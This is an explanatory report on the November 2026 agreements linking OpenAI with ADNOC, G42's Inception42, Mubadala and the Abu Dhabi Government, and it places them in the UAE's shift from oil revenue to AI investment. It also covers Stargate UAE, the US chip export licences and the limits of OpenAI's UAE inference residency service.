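# The ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI deal and Abu Dhabi's four agreements with OpenAI, November 2026

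## The companies, the institutions and the four agreements

On Monday 2 November 2026, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, ADNOC, signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group. ADNOC plans to use OpenAI's AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, across its business, from planning oil fields to trading crude. OpenAI made three other agreements with Abu Dhabi organisations the same day. They concern the emirate's written rules, the investment work of the state-owned fund Mubadala, and wider use of OpenAI's models in government, business and education across the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

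Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and then watched the signings, according to the official statement, which the state news agency WAM distributed and Gulf News published as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). The ADNOC signing took place at ADIPEC, the Abu Dhabi International Petroleum Exhibition and Conference, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). The official statement gives no venue for the other three.

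Altman attended the 2026 edition of ADIPEC, the UAE's biggest oil show, despite fears in the oil market of new American attacks on Iran and retaliatory Iranian strikes. ExxonMobil and Chevron had cancelled their executives' trips the week before, citing security, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi’s ADNOC, G42 sign deal with OpenAI* (2026).

### Who the parties are and who controls them

The Emirate of Abu Dhabi owns all of ADNOC, according to the company. ADNOC controls 96% of the UAE's oil resources and 90% of its gas, according to company figures published in JPT (2025), the magazine of the Society of Petroleum Engineers. Sultan Al Jaber is ADNOC's managing director and group chief executive, the UAE's Minister of Industry and Advanced Technology, chairman of the renewable-energy company Masdar, and executive chairman of ADNOC's international investment company, XRG, according to Masdar.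 Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, President of the UAE and ruler of Abu Dhabi, chairs ADNOC's board. In November 2025 he presided over the meeting that approved $150 billion of capital spending for 2026 to 2030, according to *UAE President chairs ADNOC Board of Directors meeting at Habshan Complex* (2025), a notice on his official website, mohamedbinzayed.ae.

G42 builds AI systems and the data centres that run them. It will supply the computing for ADNOC's agents and is building OpenAI's Stargate data centre in the UAE (Stanciuc, 2026, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, The Next Web). G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is National Security Adviser, Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the President. He and Sheikh Khaled attended the President's meeting with Altman in September 2025 (*UAE President receives OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Gulf News).

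G42 signed through a subsidiary, Inception42, which was called Inception until the middle of 2026. *Invent a Better Everyday*, a page on G42's website, still has the old name in its text ("Inception, a G42 company") beside a logo with the new one. According to Campaign Middle East, the rebrand began in June with the website, social media accounts and email templates. By 13 July the new name was in ordinary use, as in CairoScene's *Inception42 & NXT Holding Partner on Enterprise AI in the UAE* (2026). Nothing in these sources suggests a merger or a newly founded firm. Inception42 sells applied AI products, including one for the energy industry and one for health care, and markets itself as "UAE-native, sovereign by architecture". "Sovereign" in this industry means that the customer's own country keeps control of the systems and the data.

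OpenAI, with headquarters in San Francisco, is the one party that Abu Dhabi does not control, although Gulf investors have put money into it.

Mubadala is one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign investors, which are state-owned funds that invest public wealth. Its chairman is Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, another of the President's brothers.

The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) is the part of the Abu Dhabi Government that runs the emirate's digital government programme. Sheikh Khaled chairs the government's Executive Council. The DGE was already a customer of Inception42 when the company was called Inception. A notice from DGE (2026) describes their partnership on software for procurement and managing staff, which both sides said they wanted to extend to other uses.

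The President chairs the oil company, one of his brothers chairs its technology supplier, and another brother chairs the fund. The President's son heads the emirate's government and witnessed the signings. ADNOC and G42 are also business partners. In 2020 they set up AIQ, a joint venture to develop AI for the energy industry, with ADNOC holding 60% and G42 40%. JPT's *ADNOC and G42 Bring Presight into AI Venture AIQ* describes a later restructuring in which Presight, a data-analytics company in the G42 group, took 51% of AIQ. ADNOC kept 49% and received 4% of Presight.

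When an oil company buys an AI system from an unrelated supplier, the purchase is some evidence that its managers compared the alternatives and thought the price fair. ADNOC's choice of G42 is weaker evidence, because the same family oversees both companies and has its own reasons for wanting G42 to grow. This shared oversight also helps explain the programme's speed and breadth. An oil company, an investment fund and a food-safety regulator rarely sign up with the same supplier on the same day unless someone above all three wants them to.

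### Models, agents and inference

A model is a trained AI system that produces text, code or decisions from the input it receives. Developers make one by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the system predicts its training material well, and then train it further to follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT models are examples, and ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI built on top of them. News reports sometimes confuse the two. B.T.'s *Arabisk olieselskab indgår aftale med OpenAI* (2026), a Danish summary of a report by the news agency AFP, says the ADNOC system will run on ChatGPT, but according to the official statement it will run on GPT models. ADNOC is getting systems made for its own business, which need not involve the chat application that the public uses.

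An AI agent is a model with tools, data and permissions, which let it carry out a task of many steps rather than only answer questions. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to compare two ways of producing from an oil field. The software around the model passes on the request, along with a list of tools the model may call, such as a database of well measurements and a program that simulates the flow of oil underground. The model requests certain measurements, and the software fetches them. The model then requests a simulation, reads the result, and may request others with different assumptions until it can complete the comparison. Permissions limit the damage a mistake can do. An agent that can only read data may produce a bad report, but one that can also place orders or change equipment settings may do damage before anyone checks its work.

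Inference means running a trained model to get an answer, as opposed to training it. Every turn of the loop just described takes at least one run of inference, so a single agent task can take dozens. A large company that uses agents all day therefore needs a steady supply of processors. In-country inference means those processors are inside the UAE. OpenAI calls its service "UAE inference residency", and for the government project the official statement specifies real-time computation in UAE data centres on GPUs, the chips used for most AI work. The term "in-country inference" covers only where the computing happens, not where OpenAI trains its models, who can read the records of what the agents did, or which country's courts could demand those records.

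The word "frontier" has two meanings in the announcements. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time, while OpenAI Frontier is the platform for building and managing agents that OpenAI launched in February 2026. The official statement calls ADNOC the first company in the energy sector to deploy "OpenAI's frontier technology". Taken literally, that would cover any use of OpenAI's best models by any energy company anywhere, which would be hard to check. ADNOC's press release, as B.T. relayed it, claims more narrowly that ADNOC is the first energy company to use the OpenAI Frontier platform, and MEED's *Adnoc signs major AI agreement with OpenAI and G42* (2026) says much the same. The narrower version is more believable, but it is still ADNOC's own claim, and Stanciuc attributes it to the company.

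### Four agreements under several labels

News accounts from the day differ on what Abu Dhabi signed. Reuters mentioned only the ADNOC deal in its first report. The headline of The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) omits energy and investment. Free Press Journal sorted the agreements into government services, energy, investment and education. The "education" label is a little misleading because it refers to the five-year agreement with Inception42, which also covers government and business. Where "regulation" or "finance" appears as a heading, it can only refer to the project on government rules or the Mubadala agreement, respectively, and not to a fifth deal.

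According to the official statement carried by Gulf News, Sheikh Khaled watched OpenAI and Abu Dhabi organisations sign four agreements covering government, energy and investment. However, the rest of the statement describes the parties signing only three, the ADNOC, Mubadala and five-year agreements. It presents the fourth, Machine-Readable Government, as an initiative that the Abu Dhabi Government and OpenAI "have launched", so the total is four only if the initiative also has a signed document. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites the Abu Dhabi Media Office and counts the initiative among the four deals signed that Monday, which is the natural reading. The parties have not explained what kind of document it is.

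| Agreement | Parties | Purpose | Stated length | Known to be running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNOC agreement | ADNOC, G42 (through Inception42), OpenAI | Use OpenAI's agents across ADNOC's operations, starting with plans for developing oil and gas fields | "Multi-year", with no number of years | Nothing so far; no roll-out date |
| Machine-Readable Government | Abu Dhabi Government (the DGE leads), OpenAI | Put a set of policies and regulations into a form that AI systems can check permit and certificate applications against | None | One pilot, on food imports |
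| Mubadala agreement | Mubadala, Inception42, OpenAI | Analyse investments, find opportunities and assess risks | None | Nothing so far |
| Five-year Inception42 agreement | Inception42, OpenAI | Bring OpenAI's models into UAE government, business and education, including joint products for large organisations | Five years | Nothing so far |

Inception42 is a party to three of the four agreements. The exception is Machine-Readable Government, for which the official statement names no company besides OpenAI, although Inception42 already supplies the DGE with other software. Under the five-year agreement, Inception42 and OpenAI have agreed to find more customers. OpenAI contributes models and engineers, and Inception42 contributes its applied AI products and a consulting business. The other three agreements cover work for specific customers, namely ADNOC, Mubadala and the government.

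The last column of the table has only one entry, the food-import pilot at the Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority, which the official statement describes as "already in production". In software, "production" means live use on real cases, and a "pilot" is a limited trial. The two terms together suggest that officials are using AI to help check some real food-import applications. The government has not said how many applications are involved or when this began. Free Press Journal wrote, "What exists today is a single pilot," contrasting this with the emirate's aim of becoming the world's first fully "AI-native" government.

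### What the parties have not disclosed

ADNOC, G42 and OpenAI have not disclosed the value of their agreement or a date for putting the system into use, as Stanciuc reported, and the official statement gives no value for any of the four agreements. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether ADNOC has made a large commitment or bought a modest trial. It is also unclear who would pay whom. ADNOC might pay OpenAI directly for its models and G42 for computing, or it might pay Inception42 for a package and leave the two suppliers to divide the money. The second arrangement would make Inception42 a reseller of OpenAI's models, with a margin on every sale, and the five-year agreement would then be worth much more to G42 than its mild wording suggests.

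There is also little information about the agreements' dates and lengths. Only the Inception42 agreement has a stated term. "Multi-year" could mean two years or ten, and the Mubadala agreement has neither a term nor a start date. The DGE has not announced which services, or how many, will follow food imports in Machine-Readable Government.

No party has published a contract. The word "agreement" can cover a binding purchase with penalties for late delivery, and it can equally cover a statement of shared intentions that either side may drop. The missing texts would also answer several practical questions:

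- whether OpenAI may train future models on data from ADNOC, Mubadala or the government;
- who owns the systems that the partners build with that data;
- who pays if an agent's mistake causes a loss;
- whether ADNOC may switch to another company's models, and what that would cost;
- which GPT models the agreements cover, and who decides when to replace them.

The parties have said more about human control, but only in general terms. ADNOC's experts will oversee major decisions, and Abu Dhabi's officials keep the final decision on permits and certificates. Neither ADNOC nor the government has said which decisions count as major, or how much time an official will have to examine an AI assessment before approving it.

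## The UAE's move from oil revenue to AI investment, up to November 2026

Abu Dhabi pays for its AI programme largely with wealth from oil and gas. ADNOC sells the oil and pays the government through taxes, royalties and dividends. The government spends part of that money and passes much of the surplus to its sovereign investors, some of which now invest in AI. Abu Dhabi could not have built funds of this size without oil, but the funds also reinvest their own profits, so nobody can trace a particular AI investment to particular oil sales.

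### From the 2017 AI strategy to MGX

In February 2015, when the oil price had roughly halved since the previous summer, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, then Crown Prince, told a conference in Dubai that the UAE would celebrate its last barrel of oil, perhaps fifty years away, if it invested well in the meantime. Abu Dhabi was already putting oil money into technology. In 2009 one of its state investment companies had taken over the chip factories of the American company AMD and turned them into GlobalFoundries.

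The UAE government made AI national policy in October 2017, when it announced an AI strategy and appointed Omar Al Olama as minister of state for AI. A fuller version, the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031, named energy as one of the sectors to start with. The government therefore planned from early on to use AI in the oil business as well as to build a new AI industry.

G42 began in Abu Dhabi in 2018. Mubadala became a shareholder by transferring two of its companies to G42, including Khazna, which ran data centres. The American private-equity firm Silver Lake invested in 2021, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. By then G42 had promised to cut its ties with Chinese suppliers, which was a condition of working closely with American ones.

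Abu Dhabi set up a separate AI investor, MGX, in March 2024, with Mubadala and G42 as founding partners and Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman. MGX buys stakes in data centres, chip businesses and AI developers, including OpenAI. In September 2024 it joined Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock in a partnership to buy and build data centres and the power supplies for them. The partners aimed to raise $30 billion from investors and bring the total to as much as $100 billion with borrowing.

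Press reports in June 2026 linked MGX, an investment company, with a figure of $50 billion. Such a figure may refer to what the company owns, what it has promised to spend or what it hopes to raise from others, and each would involve a very different amount of Abu Dhabi's own money.

The White House announced the largest figure in March 2025, after a visit by Sheikh Tahnoon. It said the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, chips, energy and manufacturing. That averages $140 billion a year, or about a quarter of the UAE's annual GDP. To reach that total, the UAE would probably have to count borrowed money, or investments that its funds would have made anyway.

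Not all of the pledge is for AI either. Two months later, Al Jaber said that UAE investment in American energy would grow from $70 billion to $440 billion over the next decade. If that $370 billion increase counts towards the pledge, it makes up about a quarter of the total.

| Sum | Who is to provide it | Purpose | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion, 2026 to 2030 | ADNOC | Maintaining and expanding its operations | Spending plan approved by the board |
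| $1.5 billion, 2024 | Microsoft | A stake in G42 | Investment from abroad |
| Up to $100 billion | MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft, other investors and lenders | Data centres and power | Fundraising target, including debt |
| $50 billion | MGX | AI investment | Press reports, June 2026 |
| $1.4 trillion over ten years | UAE funds and companies | AI, chips, energy and manufacturing in the United States | Political pledge |

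The ADNOC plan is the firmest of the large sums in the table, and it pays mostly for oil, gas and chemicals.

### How much the UAE still depends on oil

Sectors other than oil and gas produced 77.1% of the UAE's GDP in the first quarter of 2025, according to central bank figures reported by Zawya. That is a high share for a major oil and gas exporter, and the government often cites such figures as proof that the economy has diversified.

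Oil's share of government revenue is much higher than its share of GDP. Estimates from before the war generally put it at around half for the UAE as a whole, and higher for Abu Dhabi, which has nearly all the oil. The state collects most of the profit on each barrel but taxes other business lightly, with a 5% value-added tax and, since 2023, a 9% tax on company profits. A hotel or a bank therefore adds far more to GDP than to the budget. Some of the non-oil economy, such as road building, also depends on public spending funded by oil.

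The UAE's public finances were comfortable before the war, with a surplus of 61.7 billion dirhams (about $17 billion) in the first nine months of 2025 (Varma, *UAE economy set to grow 5.6% in 2026*). In December 2025 the International Monetary Fund expected economic growth to rise from 4.8% that year to 5.0% in 2026, partly because of stronger oil and gas output (IMF, 2025).

Meanwhile, ADNOC has been expanding its oil business. The National (2026) reported in April that the company had raised the country's production capacity by nearly 40% in six years, to 4.85 million barrels a day. Capacity is the most the country could pump, and some agencies outside the UAE put it lower than ADNOC does. The company's target is 5 million barrels a day by 2027, three years earlier than it first planned. It was still aiming for that date in October 2026, according to *Adnoc prepares new wave of oil and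 gas tenders for 2027* (Gnana, 2026).

Until this year, the UAE could not use all of this capacity. OPEC+, the alliance of oil exporters that limits output to support prices, allowed it to produce 3.411 million barrels a day, according to S&P Global (2026). That left more than 1.4 million barrels a day, close to 30% of its capacity, unused.

ADNOC's $150 billion plan is also a programme for diversifying the economy. According to Mohamedbinzayed.ae, the company aims to steer $60 billion of its spending to businesses in the UAE over five years, and the scheme has helped 23,000 Emiratis into private-sector jobs since 2018. Factories that make pipes and valves for ADNOC count as non-oil industry in the GDP figures, although their main customer is an oil company.

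### The Iran war and the exit from OPEC

The war with Iran began at the end of February 2026 and largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which most Gulf oil and gas reaches the ocean. When tankers cannot leave, storage tanks fill and producers have to shut wells. OPEC's members lost 7.88 million barrels a day of production in March, according to The National (2026). UAE output fell to 1.91 million barrels a day that month, as S&P Global reported, from roughly 3.5 million in February. The UAE would probably have lost more without the pipeline that carries crude from Abu Dhabi's fields to Fujairah, a port outside the strait.

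On 28 April the UAE announced that it was leaving OPEC. The decision made little immediate difference, because the UAE could not ship its oil and so gained nothing from being allowed to pump more. An analyst quoted in Axios' *UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production* (2026) made this point but called the exit politically important.

The OPEC exit should affect the economy once the strait reopens fully. ADNOC said it would award $55 billion of contracts between 2026 and 2028, according to IntelliNews. MEED judged that the company could now spend billions more and perhaps go beyond 5 million barrels a day (*Adnoc steps up crude expansion*, 2026). Al Jaber presented the exit as part of a plan that "connects energy, technology, and industry" (Di Paola, *UAE Oil Head Says OPEC Exit Gives Ability to Speed Up Investment*, 2026).

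Forecasts for the UAE economy in 2026 fell several times. In April the IMF cut its growth forecast from 5% to 3.1% (The National, 2026). By June the central bank expected growth of 1.7% (CBUAE, 2026). In July IMF staff expected GDP to be slightly lower than in 2025, according to TradeArabia.

The IMF staff blamed this damage mainly on tourism, transport, trade and real estate, the industries that the UAE had built up to depend less on oil. The government budget would stay in surplus, thanks partly to "favourable oil revenues", according to CFI.co's *The IMF's Wartime Audit of the UAE* (2026). The recovery also depends on oil. CBUAE forecasts growth of 9.8% in 2027, mainly because it assumes that oil and gas output will return to normal and then rise.

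The war has therefore strengthened the case for diversifying, but it has also shown that the choice of new industry matters. The IMF again urged the region to diversify, according to Gulf Times. War drives away visitors, cargo and property buyers. Computing has an advantage because a data centre can sell its services abroad by cable rather than by tanker. However, it also needs imported chips, a steady power supply and customers who trust that the building won't be attacked. Investors were already more cautious in 2026. The Institute of International Finance, a banking industry group, expected capital flows into the UAE to fall from about $124 billion in 2025 to $109 billion, as Saeed reported. It called the country's growth story "more exposed, more security-conscious, and more expensive" than before.

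### Al Jaber's ADIPEC address

Al Jaber opened ADIPEC on 2 November with a speech that was mostly about the war. According to Al Bayan's *سلطان الجابر* (2026), he said the world had drawn nearly a billion barrels from its oil stocks since the disruption in Hormuz began. Diesel stocks in some markets had fallen to their lowest for the season in 35 years. Freight and logistics had risen from about 5% of the cost of a barrel to 30%.

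He argued from these figures that energy security now depends on getting fuel to the customer as well as on where it comes from. He asked for more storage, refineries closer to buyers and safer routes. Gnana (2026), in *Dr Sultan Al Jaber urges energy security overhaul*, summed up the appeal as a call for investment in AI and resilient supply chains.

Al Jaber presented AI as a way to run this larger system. He wanted the industry to go beyond automating single operations and build energy systems that predict risks, perform better and lower the cost of producing each barrel. He then announced the partnership with OpenAI and G42, which he said would improve field operations, well management and trading. People would remain responsible for keeping supplies flowing. The headline of the organiser's press release, dmg events' *HE Dr Sultan Al Jaber and Sam Altman highlight energy, AI* (2026),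 named energy, AI and investment together.

This argument is stronger for drilling than for freight. Agents that compare drilling plans may well cut the cost of extracting oil. They can do little about freight that has become expensive because of attacks on shipping, and by Al Jaber's own figures, freight was where costs had jumped. A trading agent might find a cheaper route or a better-placed buyer, but that would save little compared with reopening the strait.

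He linked AI to investment through confidence in the country. Emarat Al Youm's *سلطان الجابر* (2026) reports him as saying that when the country was tested, skilled people and capital stayed in the UAE, investment continued and the economy kept growing. The claim that capital stayed is compatible with the Institute of International Finance's forecast of smaller inflows rather than capital flight. The claim of continued growth is more doubtful, because it fits the central bank's June forecast of 1.7% but not the IMF staff's view a month later.

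### The Ruwais gas decision

On the day of the OpenAI signing, ADNOC also announced at ADIPEC that it had taken the final investment decision on the Ruwais Diyab gas project in the west of the emirate, committing the money to build it. The field should produce 345 million cubic feet of raw gas a day from 2029 and continue for at least 25 years, according to Sengupta's *ADNOC reaches FID for Ruwais Diyab development*. ADNOC says output could later rise to 1 billion cubic feet a day.

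The gas is "unconventional", meaning it sits in dense rock and will not flow easily into an ordinary well. Companies usually have to drill many wells and crack the rock with high-pressure fluid, so the cost of each well largely determines whether a project is profitable. This is a natural place for AI to help, and Sengupta lists AI-enabled drilling among the methods ADNOC intends to use. Neither ADNOC's announcement nor the OpenAI agreement links this work to OpenAI's agents.

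The plan is more modest than an earlier target of 1 billion cubic feet a day by 2030, which MEES, an energy newsletter, reported in February 2025. The first stage now approved would supply about a third of that. The larger volume is still possible but now has no date.

ADNOC intends the gas for homes and industry in the UAE and for export as liquefied natural gas. The announcement also mentioned demand from AI data centres, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«أدنوك» تقرّ الاستثمار النهائي في «حوض الذياب» للغاز* (2026). By a rough calculation, efficient power stations could turn the first stage's output into about 2 gigawatts of electricity. The AI campus planned in Abu Dhabi is to reach 5 gigawatts, so data centres could in principle use all of this gas and more. ADNOC also said that an earlier project, the $6.2 billion Umm Shaif Gas Cap, would help to power AI infrastructure, according to Invest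 with Abu Dhabi's *ADNOC accelerates gas growth strategy with US$6.2bn final investment decision*.

### Whether AI is replacing oil

In 2026 the UAE invested in AI without giving up oil and gas. That year it left OPEC so that it could pump more oil, kept its target of 5 million barrels a day and committed itself to a gas field that should still be producing in the 2050s. On 5 November, three days after he watched the OpenAI signings, Sheikh Khaled told the executive committee of ADNOC's board that the company should keep investing in production capacity and use advanced technology to operate more efficiently, according to Al Bayan's *خالد بن محمد بن زايد يترأس اجتماع اللجنة التنفيذية لمجلس إدارة "أدنوك"* (2026).

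Oil revenue funds the UAE's investment in AI, and ADNOC hopes that AI will make oil and gas cheaper to produce. AI also creates new demand for the country's gas. This suggests that success in AI would prolong the oil business, at least for the next decade or two. The UAE could still later achieve its older aim of living without oil, if MGX's investments grow enough to support the state. The two aims do not conflict as long as oil sells well.

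Abu Dhabi publishes no separate figure for what it earns from AI. Any such income could come from several places, and each is hard to count:

- G42 earns money from sales, but some of its customers are Abu Dhabi's own government departments and companies. When ADNOC pays G42, the money moves from one part of the emirate's economy to another, and only sales to outsiders bring in something new.
- MGX may have made large gains on its stakes in AI companies. Until it sells the shares or receives dividends, these are gains on paper, and they could shrink if investors lose their enthusiasm for AI.
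- ADNOC may save money by using AI, and these savings would reach the government as higher oil profits.

The savings may be the easiest of the three to imagine at scale. If AI cut the cost of producing a barrel by one dollar, ADNOC would save about $1.2 billion a year at an output of 3.4 million barrels a day. That would easily justify a large software contract, but it is small compared with swings in the oil market, where a $10 fall in the price of a barrel would cost the company ten times as much.

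## Stargate UAE and the computing kept inside the country, 2025 to 2026

The largest AI project inside the UAE is a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI. Both figures refer to the electricity the computers can draw, the usual measure of an AI data centre's size. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that at full capacity the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

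### The agreements of May 2025

President Trump and Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed attended the unveiling of the campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. G42 would build it on a ten-square-mile site and American companies would help to operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The department stressed that nearly half of the world's people live within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for a data centre there to serve them quickly.

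Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has said that 1 gigawatt would be enough to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. His remark appears in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Oracle is a partner in the project, so he has a reason to promote it. But if he is even roughly right, most of a 5-gigawatt campus would have to serve customers abroad.

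OpenAI announced its part a week after the unveiling, in *Introducing Stargate UAE*. Stargate is the company's programme for building very large data centres, and this would be the first one outside the United States. According to Inc. Arabia's *The UAE unveils the world’s biggest AI campus outside the US*, G42 builds the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies networking and security. The Japanese investment group SoftBank is also a partner, with a less definite role.

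In return, the UAE promised to invest in Stargate data centres in the United States. The official Emirati account, mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), said that UAE entities would expand their investments in American digital infrastructure, "in projects such as Stargate U.S." The White House described a firmer commitment, under which the UAE would build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, projects that the 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi will cost $37.9 billion. At that price per gigawatt, matching the whole campus would cost about $190 billion.

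### What was running by December 2026

OpenAI had said in May 2025 that the first 200 megawatts would go live in 2026. That October, G42 expected the full gigawatt to take three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). In December, Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, narrowed the date for the first 200 megawatts to the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 people were then working on the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June 2026 the date had slipped to "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Nagraj reported on 8 December in *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete.

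Engineers must install and test chips in a finished building before it can operate as a data centre. The UAE's ambassador in Washington confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the country and that more were on the way, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy also expected 500 megawatts in 2026, whereas everyone else gave 200. Epoch AI projected that both buildings would be operating by the start of December 2026, based on what it could see of the site in November 2025. By early December 2026, G42 had finished the first phase of construction and at least some chips were in the country, but it was still unconfirmed that 200 megawatts of computers were running.

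OpenAI was running models in the UAE before then. It switched on its UAE inference service in August, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*, and the food-import pilot uses that service. Unless part of Stargate opened early, the service must have run in other data centres. The November agreements therefore do not have to wait for Stargate, although ADNOC may need Stargate's capacity if it uses agents across the whole company.

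### The American chip licences

Since 2023 American companies have needed a government licence to send the most advanced AI chips to the UAE. US officials mainly feared that China would get the chips or be able to use them.

G42 was a particular worry because it had used equipment from Huawei, the Chinese technology company under American sanctions, and had worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI during the pandemic. Its investment arm also held shares in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In January 2024 the chairman of the US House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42. The company said it was already removing Chinese equipment, and its investment arm sold its Chinese holdings.

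In the May 2025 agreement, the UAE went further and agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, The Straits Times reported. It also promised strict measures against diversion, the passing of chips to buyers the United States has not approved. The two governments would tighten checks on who uses the computers, and the U.S. Department of Commerce said the capacity was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

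The chips did not follow at once. In June 2025 American officials had still not decided on the security conditions or how to enforce the agreement, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements. Going by Epoch AI's estimate of the first phase's computing power, these chips would supply between a third and two thirds of it, depending on whether a "chip" means one processor or a pair, and the rest would need further licences.

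Supporters of the chip exports thought the United States would gain more by supplying the Gulf than by holding back. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, stressed that American firms would run the data centres and sell cloud services from them to the whole region (UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*). David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that Gulf states would otherwise buy from Huawei. He also thought the fear of smuggling was exaggerated, because the chips come in racks that weigh about two tons and an inspector can count them at the data centre.

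Critics in Congress and at research institutes replied that a Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent time on them through a subsidiary or a front company. Some also objected to putting so much computing power in an authoritarian state, whose government might use it as leverage. Others suspected a conflict of interest. In May 2025, the month of the campus agreement, a cryptocurrency company part-owned by the Trump family announced that MGX would use its stablecoin for a $2 billion investment. Democratic senators asked whether this had helped the UAE get the chips, and the White House denied any connection.

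The critics were right that counting racks does not show who is using them. Customer checks can show this if the operators do them well. Washington can put more pressure on Oracle or Microsoft than on G42, so the computing that G42 sells directly is harder to police. The argument about Huawei was weak in the short run, because American officials estimated in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and China wanted most of them. The argument may be stronger by the time G42 builds the later phases of the campus.

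### How in-country inference works

ADNOC and the Abu Dhabi Government may have negotiated special terms with OpenAI. The company's standard terms are still the best available guide to what its UAE service does. One set covers ChatGPT for organisations, and the other covers the API, the interface through which a customer's own software calls OpenAI's models. Put together, they give a fairly clear picture of where a request goes:

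1. The customer's software encrypts the request and sends it to an address for the UAE region. For the American and European regions, OpenAI promises that the request stays encrypted until it is inside the region. It gives no such promise for the UAE, so a server abroad may be able to read the request on its way.
2. Ordinary processors check the user's account, choose a route for the request and extract the text from any PDF or Word files. Under OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, this work may take place outside the UAE.
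3. GPUs in the UAE run the model and produce the answer. This is the part that OpenAI guarantees.
4. If the model uses an outside tool, such as a web search or another company's application, the information it sends falls under that company's terms and may go abroad.
5. OpenAI returns the answer. It stores conversations, files and backups in the UAE, but may keep account details, billing records and usage statistics elsewhere.

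A customer might choose the UAE service to keep a confidential report in the country, but OpenAI could still extract the report's text on a machine abroad. OpenAI answers "No" to the question of whether all processing stays in the region.

By default, OpenAI also keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these can include prompts and answers. Customers in the UAE region must use controls that normally keep their content out of the logs. They need additional approval from OpenAI, a requirement it does not state for any other region.

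Running a model in the UAE is different from storing data there, training the model or controlling its weights (its numerical settings). Anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough processors can run the model without the developer's involvement.

| | What happens in the UAE | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data storage | OpenAI has offered it since November 2025 | OpenAI, within settings that the customer chooses |
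| Inference | OpenAI has offered it since August 2026, for some models | OpenAI |
| Training of the GPT models | Not part of the service | OpenAI |
| Model weights | The processors need a copy in order to run the model | OpenAI, which has announced no transfer to Abu Dhabi |

The service has improved quickly but is behind what OpenAI offers elsewhere. At the end of August, customers in the UAE could use only GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI. By October they also had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and by late November ChatGPT customers had the whole GPT-5.6 family. Meanwhile, OpenAI had released GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models but offered regional processing for GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra only in the United States and Europe. An organisation in Abu Dhabi therefore had to choose between the newest models and local processing, unless it had a private arrangement.

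The limits on agents matter more for ADNOC. According to OpenAI, "workspace agents", which carry out tasks within an organisation's ChatGPT account, were not available with UAE inference in late November. ADNOC plans to use a different product, OpenAI Frontier, so this doesn't rule out its plans, but it suggests that the local service still needed work before it could run agents across an oil company.

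### Data ownership, American law and the risk of a cut-off

The Abu Dhabi Government owns the data that the government project's system generates, and nobody will use that data to train AI models, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi & OpenAI Launch Machine-Readable Government Initiative* (2026). The parties have not published equivalent promises for ADNOC or Mubadala. Both would have some protection under the standard API terms, since OpenAI does not train on customers' data unless they opt in.

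Stanciuc reported that the partners intend to combine OpenAI's models with ADNOC's industrial data. They could let a model look things up in ADNOC's records without changing its weights, or they could train a special version on the records. If they trained a special version, ADNOC would still own its data, but the new model might only run on OpenAI's systems. A promise not to train OpenAI's general models on that data would not settle who owned the new model.

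Processing data inside the UAE lets organisations obey rules against sending sensitive data abroad. It also keeps the content away from the courts and police of any third country that might otherwise have hosted the computers, and makes it easier for Emirati regulators to inspect the operation. The government wants local processing largely for these reasons. A private company or a resident might see it differently, because local processing doesn't protect them from the Emirati state.

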